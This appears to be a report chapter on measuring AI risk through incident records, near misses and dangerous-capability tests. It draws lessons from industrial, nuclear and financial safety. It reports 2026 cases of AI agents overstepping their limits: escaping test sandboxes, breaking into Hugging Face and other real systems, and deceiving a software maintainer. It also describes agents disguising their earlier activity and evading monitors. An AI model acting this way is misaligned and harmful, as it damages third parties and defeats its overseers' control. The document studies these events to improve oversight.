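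National figures do not fit a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that the US recordable injury rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. Comparing a rate with a count is a little unfair, because a growing workforce will have more deaths at the same risk. But the pattern also appears when both are rates, as in US construction, where the non-fatal injury rate fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off.

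Mining provides better evidence for the pyramid. Yorio and Moore used records from more than 25,000 sites, and they explained in an interview, ISHN's *The safety triangle*, that the result depended on how they defined severity. When they ranked injuries by working days lost, the link with deaths weakened steadily as the injuries became less severe. This steady weakening disappeared when they used the mining regulator's categories. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) also found that less severe incidents at a mine could predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats.

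These results can be reconciled with those from construction. Thousands of mines provide data on many more deaths than ten companies do, and a mine with unstable roofs will probably have both more broken arms and more deaths. Minor harms can warn of major ones when they share a cause. Minor injuries at Texas City did not warn of the explosion, because a sprained ankle and an overfilled tower have almost no causes in common. For AI, a rise in successful small cyberattacks might well warn of a large one, since the attackers need many of the same skills.

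Oguz Erkal and Hallowell propose an indicator that doesn't depend on injuries. An observer lists the hazards on a site that carry more than 1,500 joules of energy, the ones most likely to kill or seriously injure somebody, and records what share have an adequate safeguard. A safeguard counts only if it targets that hazard, works when properly installed and still works when a worker makes a mistake, so warning signs and training don't qualify. In their example, a crew lifting a pipe shelter by crane faced nine such hazards and had adequate safeguards for five, a score of 56 per cent. The example illustrates the calculation, but showing that sites with higher scores have fewer deaths would take a separate study. The same approach would suit AI: an evaluator could list a model's dangerous capabilities and record which ones have a safeguard that has passed a serious test.

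### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

The tower at Texas City had near misses before the explosion. In the previous five years, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument in more than three quarters of the tower's startups. The vent stack had also released flammable material eight times, and BP investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents. Engineers also call such near misses "precursors."

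In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same terrain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The US government set up a confidential reporting system for all airlines in 1976, partly in response.

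A single near miss can therefore identify a particular danger, but an airline with many incidents isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with few. *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) compared major US airlines in the 1990s and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, lower passenger death rates. Fatal crashes were so rare that chance could have produced the pattern, and careful airlines may also report more incidents. Either way, passengers could not have used incident rates to work out which airline to avoid.

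Nuclear regulators weigh precursors instead of just counting them. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. Analysts start with an event tree of the safeguards between the first failure and an accident. Anything that failed in the real event gets a failure probability of 1. Anything that worked or wasn't needed keeps its normal failure probability, because it might have failed on another day.

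Suppose a cooling pump breaks down and the backup starts as it should. If the backup normally fails once in 100 attempts, and operators would then fail to restore cooling in time once in ten, the event had a conditional probability of core damage of

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

The Commission treats an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Adding the probabilities for all events and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives a rough accident rate, even if few or no accidents have happened.

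The Three Mile Island accident shows how such an analysis could have helped. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and the crew found the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. By March 1979 the company had still not given its customers new instructions. That month a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted.

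Precursor analysis was less successful at forecasting the accident rate. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) reviewed about 19,400 reports of events at US plants from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. From these, it estimated a rate of 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. US reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another such accident, when the estimated rate implied at least seven. The estimate may have been too high from the start, or plants may have become safer because engineers took the precursors seriously.

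An AI incident is much harder to weigh in this way. Engineers know how often a backup pump fails because they have tested such pumps thousands of times. If an AI agent evades one monitoring system and a second one catches it, nobody has a comparable failure rate for the second. The monitors' failures may also not be independent, because whatever let the agent past the first could also help it past the second.

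### A preparedness index before COVID-19

The Global Health Security Index was designed to measure countries' readiness for a pandemic. Its first edition, published in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared, scored 195 countries on a 100-point scale. The United States came first with 83.5, the United Kingdom second, and New Zealand 35th. The United States and the United Kingdom then suffered some of the highest death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand kept the virus out for most of the first two years.

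Three countries are too few to judge the index by, but a larger study also found that it predicted outcomes poorly. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for factors such as age, it found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The index mostly measured laws, plans and laboratories, which a country can have but use late or not at all.

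However, a later study, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality after two corrections. It used estimates of all the extra deaths during the pandemic, because countries with weak health systems miss many COVID-19 deaths, and it adjusted for the older populations of rich countries.

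The studies disagree largely because they used different outcomes. Countries that can count their dead look worse than countries that can't, so a good indicator can appear to fail because the data on harm are bad. Still, an index whose value depends this much on later corrections is a poor basis for confidence in any one country. Rankings of AI governance are also based mostly on laws, institutions and plans, and nobody can yet compare the rankings with any outcome.

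### Early warnings of financial crises

Economists have had many more crises to learn from. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) studied 76 crises in 20 countries between 1970 and 1995. It set a threshold for each indicator and counted every month the indicator was beyond that threshold as a signal. A signal was correct if a crisis followed within 24 months and a false alarm otherwise.

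The best indicator was an overvalued currency. It gave a signal in 25 per cent of the months in the two years before a crisis and in 5 per cent of other months. It gave at least one signal before 57 per cent of crises, and a crisis followed about two thirds of its signals.

That success rate was largely due to how common crises were. About 28 per cent of the months in the data fell within the two years before a crisis. If only 1 per cent had, about 5 per cent of the alarms from an equally accurate signal would have been correct. Most alarms about a rare AI catastrophe would be false for the same reason.

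The economists had also chosen their thresholds using the same crises that the indicators were supposed to predict. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (Berg and Pattillo, 1999) ran a harder test, checking how well three models proposed before 1997 would have predicted that year's Asian crisis. Two were of no use. The third, by Kaminsky and colleagues, was somewhat informative but still unreliable.

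Later work on financial crises has been more encouraging. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) used data from 42 countries since 1950. When both credit and asset prices had grown rapidly for three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three was about 40 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times. More than half of these warnings were therefore false alarms, but a central bank could reasonably respond to one by making banks hold more capital, which is tolerable even if no crisis comes. A complete halt to lending would need much stronger evidence. Similarly, a warning about AI that justifies more testing may not justify a halt.

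### Which lessons carry over to AI

An AI company doesn't need a long record to avoid BP's main mistake. BP's managers could have worked out from the design of the plant that preventing falls would not stop a tower from overflowing. Similarly, a developer can see that training a chatbot to be more polite does nothing to stop it from helping with a cyberattack. The Poisson calculation also applies to AI. If a safeguard fails five times in 1,000 test attacks one month and nine times the next, chance could easily explain the difference. A company would be hasty to announce a decline in safety from that result, or an improvement if the numbers were reversed.

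The lesson about incentives probably applies more strongly to AI. After the Texas City explosion, an outside investigator could go through more than 30,000 documents and compare the injury rate with what had happened. An AI company can adjust both its models and the tests it reports, and without a disaster there may be no such investigation. A regulator that attaches rewards or penalties to an indicator should therefore have someone other than the company collect at least part of the data.

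AI developers can't borrow thresholds or probabilities from these fields. Economists could set thresholds because they had data on 76 crises, and even then most of their models failed on the next one. Mining researchers could compare deaths across thousands of sites. An AI developer can draw an event tree for a loss of control, which may well reveal a missing safeguard, but most of the probabilities on it would be guesses. Evaluators can choose a capability threshold by reasoning about what an attacker would need, but they should expect to revise it, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to judge whether it is too high or too low.

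## AI incident records and near misses

AI has caused thousands of recorded incidents, though no catastrophe. In the chain of events that could lead to a catastrophe, these incidents are the closest step to it that happens often enough to count. But most of them become public through the news, so the records partly measure what journalists choose to cover.

### Two databases

The larger of the two main public records is the AI Incidents Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its software collects news articles, groups those about the same event and labels the event an incident if AI has led to harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could. AI also writes the explanation for each label. For example, the OECD recorded an incident when attackers used AI-written code to take control of industrial equipment. The OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Models Raise Global Security Concerns*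 (2026) covers official worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, and classes them as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm.

In mid-September 2026, two OECD pages gave different totals for AI incidents and hazards, about 17,629 and about 17,048, so the total is only approximate. The OECD's monitor was adding about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

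The AI Incident Database is smaller and relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The database is meant to cover "harms or near harms". It held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, up from 1,140 in mid-2025.

The database is also growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025. Atherton also lists 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 for May to July 2026. The gap in the numbering implies 109 for February to April 2026. If the average had stayed at about 106 a quarter, chance would usually have moved the count by only about 10 in either direction, so the jump to 148 is probably a real change in what the editors recorded. It may or may not reflect a change in risk.

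### What moves the counts besides risk

Editors of the AI Incident Database often add old cases. In early 2026 they added several fake videos of Croatian public figures from 2023 and 2024. In September they added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest for stalking had made the news in 2022. A chart of incidents by entry date would show all of these as part of a rise in 2026.

Most entries also have little to do with catastrophe, however serious they are for the people involved. Other entries added that September included one about a medical transcription tool that falsely recorded a patient as a drug user and one about a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour.

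Press attention affects the OECD's figures even more directly. One entry, the OECD's *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense* (2026), is for an open letter that more than 100 technology companies signed about AI-driven cyberattacks. To try to correct for press attention, the OECD also shows incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. But news coverage is a poor measure of exposure. If a stock-market boom doubled the number of articles about AI, the share would halve with no change in the number of incidents.

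Incident counts also depend on definitions. If an AI agent escaped from a test and harmed nobody, the AI Incident Database could include the escape as a near harm, and the OECD's monitor could label it a hazard. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, would not count it, because their definition requires a consequence such as injury, property loss or disruption to infrastructure. They also cite official EU figures showing that the share of businesses using AI rose across industries between 2023 and 2025. That growth would raise all three counts even if AI became no more dangerous.

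Reporting duties may have the largest effect. In the peer-reviewed study *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's filings with the securities regulator over the following 12 months.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
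| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents and found no disclosure that their search had missed. With no misses in 40 incidents, the calculation used for years without a catastrophe gives an upper bound of 7.2 per cent on the miss rate.

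The companies may not have broken any rule, because US law requires them to report cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors but had no equivalent requirement for AI incidents. The few disclosures mostly concerned financial losses or legal proceedings, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. Severity made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed an incident, although with only seven disclosures the study could easily have missed one. Near misses are especially unlikely to appear in filings because they usually cost little and lead to no lawsuit.

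If a new law had required these companies to name all 307 incidents in their filings, the number named would have risen 77-fold with no change in the technology. Incident counts could rise similarly in Europe when companies begin reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had reached other people's computer systems during testing, a kind of event much closer to the pathway to catastrophe.

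OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software in an environment without internet access. The agents got online anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. None of this improved their test scores. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

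Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and described the findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the worst incident, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

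The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, though most of the actions came from one sustained episode. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

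By September the numbers were much larger. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents occurred both in internal testing and in the real world, and included both failed and successful attempts. Most were not known to have caused harm.

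That total combines failures in use with failures found in testing. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure in use because nobody had planned it, even though it happened during a test. Some of the other incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, and a company that tests harder will find more such failures.

### Why the count and the rate can disagree

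Mills notes that companies perform hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even a small percentage of misbehaviour adds up to a large number. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs. Suppose a company found that rate in 200,000 runs one year. The next year it halves the rate but does four times as many runs. (Apart from the 1.5 per cent, these numbers are invented.)

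| | Runs | Rate | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200,000 | 1.5% | 3,000 |
| Second year | 800,000 | 0.75% | 6,000 |

If a company's models complete four times as many runs and misbehave half as often per run, the number of cases of misbehaviour doubles. A newspaper could then report that misbehaviour had doubled while the company reported that it had halved, and both would be right. The rate is the better guide to whether the models have improved, but the count can be the better guide to the total danger. If each case had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a rise from about 3,000 to 6,000 cases would raise the chance of a disaster from about 0.3 to 0.6 per cent, even though each run had become safer.

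Real rates are difficult to compare because they measure different things.

| Tests | Rate per run | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 0.004% (6 of 141,006) | Break-ins to real systems |
| Opus 5.5 | 1.5% | Attempts to escape when the task was impossible otherwise |
| AISI | 8.2% (10 of 122) | Unsanctioned actions with internet access |

The highest of these rates, AISI's, is nearly 2,000 times the lowest, Anthropic's, but the gap does not measure the difference in how dangerous their agents were. Anthropic's denominator includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. If Claude came across an open connection in only a small fraction of those runs, the rate in that fraction would be far higher than 0.004 per cent.

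### Did anything warn of them?

A public warning had come in April. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told an earlier version of Mythos to try to escape a restricted environment, and it succeeded. The experiment showed that a model could get out, but not that one would do so without being told to.

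OpenAI had more specific warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and noticed that agents were going online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, about six weeks after the first of these signs and two weeks after the alert. OpenAI began stopping the runs on 19 July.

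The lead time was therefore long enough for OpenAI to act, but the company had no rule that connected the signal to a response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI later found another possible leading indicator that had gone unmeasured. During a training run that had contributed to the main model, complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training progressed. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing the monitor on an incident it already understood, much as the economists had chosen their thresholds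 using crises that had already happened. The test also can't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms.

The other two cases came with much less warning. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. An OECD entry on these incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September. At AISI, the agents misbehaved for up to three days before a general security alarm went off. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

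### Precursors or faulty tests?

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure to give the model the right goals). Its models were doing what the test had asked and had been wrongly told that everything around them was simulated. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) likewise quotes experts who blame preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents, but eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) relays a report that all three companies' cases involved the vendor Irregular. Three incidents linked to one faulty vendor are weaker evidence of a general trend than three unrelated incidents would be. However, the break-in at Hugging Face and the events at AISI began in those organisations' own test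 environments.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case a "warning shot". The testing organisations METR and Redwood Research sent researchers to OpenAI to investigate it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Mills reports that some people inside OpenAI disagree and see the case as a one-off caused by unusual tests of an unreleased model.

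In a precursor analysis, nuclear engineers would count a faulty set-up as one of the barriers that failed and ask which others failed with it, so they would not have to choose between these readings.

| Barrier | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents broke through it | Missing by mistake | Left open on purpose |
| Safeguards used in released products | Reduced | Not in place | Filters switched off |
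| The model's own restraint | Failed in many agents; some refused to take part | One model stopped when it recognised a real target; two did not | Failed in 10 of 122 runs |
| Monitoring | Raised alerts, but the test continued | Missed the incidents for up to three months | Raised an alarm after the event |
| People outside the test | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July | At least two of the three organisations had noticed nothing | A maintainer refused the code |

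The first two rows support the interpretation that the tests were faulty. Evaluators can fix the flaws in isolation, and released products have safeguards that these agents lacked. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into other systems can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

The third row is more worrying because a model's restraint, or lack of it, carries over into ordinary use, where people deliberately give agents internet access. Four of Anthropic's runs are especially hard to blame on the test, because in each one Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real and continued the attack. Misleading instructions do not fully explain AISI's results either, since some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. If the rate fell 100-fold but agents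 did 100 times as many runs, the number of incidents would stay the same.

These cases are therefore best treated as precursors that mainly show the early steps toward a catastrophe. They are good evidence that agents can get past safeguards and will sometimes do so to complete an ordinary task, but much weaker evidence about the later steps. The agents were looking for test answers, the damage was limited, and people stopped the runs once they decided to. A catastrophe would require much greater harm, and probably an agent that people could not stop.

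### Seven indicators and six levels

In February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposed a way to track such behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list the signs they would expect to see (indicators), then look for documented cases of each (indications). The right-hand column below lists which of the institute's seven indicators fit the later test cases, though some of these classifications are debatable.

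| Indicator | Meaning | In the 2026 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Unclear |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control | OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | AISI's agent used false identities |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown or correction, including by hiding errors | AISI's agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless |
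| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access or data beyond what is allowed | Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic obtained both |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training | Possible at OpenAI, where training had rewarded cheating |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour after release | No sign |

The list anticipated much of what happened, but the institute's evidence for it is uneven. Its examples of goal misgeneralisation are a game-playing program that ran to the end of a level instead of collecting a coin, and a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of AI-written files. Flawed code is a real problem, but human programmers write it too, and it provides little evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system.

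The institute combines the indicators into its warning scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Main evidence | Type of indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Baseline | No indications anywhere | None |
| 1. Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | Leading |
| 2. Medium | Several studies pointing to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in deployed systems | Mixed |
| 3. High | Consistent patterns of incidents across deployments | Mostly lagging |
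| 4. Severe | Widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm | Lagging |
| 5. Emergency | Loss of effective control, with harm at scale | Lagging |

The scale's lower levels are leading indicators and its higher levels are lagging ones, so a government that waited for level 4 before preparing a response would lose most of the scale's value as a warning.

The 2026 cases are also hard to place on the scale. AISI's agents misbehaved in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But one of them arguably showed three indicators and tried to conceal what it had done, and the scale lists both of those under level 4. The institute takes no position on the current level, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators had already appeared in evidence that included deployed systems. If so, the world had passed level 1 before the scale was published.

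Another problem is that the scale attaches no numbers to words such as "isolated" and "widespread". In the invented example above, the company's count of events doubled even though its models improved. If those events had happened in deployed systems, the warning level could have gone up. The scale would work better if each level specified a rate under stated conditions, with a separate trigger for any single event serious enough to need an immediate response.

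### What a near-miss report should record

To weigh these events as nuclear engineers do, analysts would need failure rates for the safeguards that held. Nobody has measured, for example, how often a maintainer would accept malicious code like the code in AISI's test. AISI could say only that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A useful report would therefore list every safeguard and whether it failed, held, was switched off or never existed, so that other people could test the ones that held.

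The report would also need to state the exposure, including the runs in which nothing went wrong, and the unit of counting. AISI's findings can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or a handful of connected behaviours, and a database that mixed these units would be useless for calculating rates. The report would also need to include shared causes, such as a supplier that several companies used, and the times of the first sign, the first alert and the final shutdown, which would show how much lead time there had been.

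Some records of AI incidents may soon be available. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including the chipmaker Nvidia, to disclose certain mishaps with agents and keep detailed records of them. These mishaps would include unauthorised access, data breaches and cases where an agent keeps probing a target after suspicion arises. Companies would also have to report exposure before anyone could calculate an incident rate. Governments are further behind. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

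Written reports may not be enough for the most serious cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar events. Such a search would have been useful at OpenAI, where the rising rates of cheating were discovered only after the break-in.

Companies also need a reason to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching 141,006 runs, and a company that searched none would have had nothing to disclose. Each report should therefore state how many runs the company checked and how, so that regulators don't mistake a careful company for a dangerous one.

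## Tests of dangerous capabilities

Incident records reveal a danger only after an AI system has done something wrong. A dangerous-capability evaluation can reveal it earlier, because it tests whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm, and developers can run it before release. Hacking is the best case for checking how well these evaluations predict real attacks, since researchers can see both the test scores and many of the later attacks.

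### From a threat scenario to a score

An evaluation begins with a threat scenario, which sets out who might cause harm and how. For example, criminals might use an AI agent to take over a company's network and demand a ransom. Evaluators choose a part of the scenario that AI could make much easier and turn it into a task with a clear finish. The UK's AISI used to adapt "capture the flag" puzzles, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and barely represented the monitoring that defenders use. AISI therefore began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers.

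The next stage is elicitation, in which evaluators try to draw out the model's best performance. A language model only produces text, so they connect it to a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. They also give it tools and a budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They often switch off its safeguards to learn what it could do for an attacker who had got past them. After several runs, they score the results and compare them with a capability threshold.

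The table shows these stages in AISI's hardest test so far, based on AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Stage | In the Zero Energy test |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | An attacker breaks into a company that does sensitive research |
| Task | Obtain a scrambled copy of the password for the research network's main administrator account, starting without a login |
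| Elicitation | A computer set up for hacking, no human help, safeguards off |
| Scoring | Share of completed runs that reach the goal, plus time and cost |
| Threshold | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability |

Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The definition is verbal, so someone still has to judge whether a simulated network counts as a hardened target. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model's early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. This standard is cautious because it treats uncertainty about whether a model has reached the level as a reason to act.

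### Setting the alarm early

An alarm set at the dangerous level itself would go off too late. Developers test at intervals, so a model could pass the level between two tests, and stronger safeguards take time to build. Evaluators can therefore set an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level. If ability doubles every d months, and t is the time between tests plus the time needed to respond, the early-warning threshold E for a dangerous level D is

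E = D × 2^(−t/d)

If a company tests its models every three months and needs another three to strengthen its safeguards, t is six months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would put the early-warning threshold at 59 per cent of the dangerous level. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which would lower the threshold to 41 per cent.

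A company that kept the November threshold would have had about three and a half months between the alarm level and the dangerous level. If a model crossed the alarm level just after a test, the company would find out three months later, with about two weeks left. Two models then beat both of AISI's trends by a wide margin. An early-warning threshold therefore depends on a forecast of progress and fails when progress speeds up.

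Counting the steps of an attack that a model completes gives earlier warning than scoring only whole attacks. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole attack with probability p^32. A model with a 90 per cent chance of completing each step would finish only 3 per cent of attacks. At 95 per cent it would finish 19 per cent, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them, but the pattern explains why scores for whole attacks can stay near zero and then jump.

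### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16. Step counts would therefore have shown models halfway through the range before any of them finished it.

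The test conditions favored the model, which started with access to the network, had nobody defending against it, and faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but left open whether it could attack better-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the model finished it in 2 of 10 runs, while AISI later reported 3 of 10. Axios concluded that defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

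| Results published | Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
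| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes, or larger, would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, is more informative because no model had finished it before.

The December results are much harder to attribute to chance. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weak path for the model to find. It had separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that looked for attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber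 test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to last a lot longer.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At 95 per cent confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent under these conditions. The agents also designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

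AISI thinks the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more reserved, finding that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what counts as "hardened", so testers with different standards could disagree about whether the same model meets it.

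### Did the attacks follow the tests?

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a major attack on about 30 organisations by a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This was seven months before any model finished The Last Ones. AI did roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the attack and people did the rest, whereas AISI's test gave the model no human help. A warning triggered only when a model could complete a whole attack alone would have missed this one.

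Attacks rose more broadly after the April tests. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Martin described much the same situation on 3 November in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, without a matching rise in exploitation.

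Then, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The two November reports may not conflict, since one is about the exploitation of software flaws and the other is about attackers' use of AI. Still, the public learned of the rise more than two months after it began, so the lagging indicator was late even as a record of harm.

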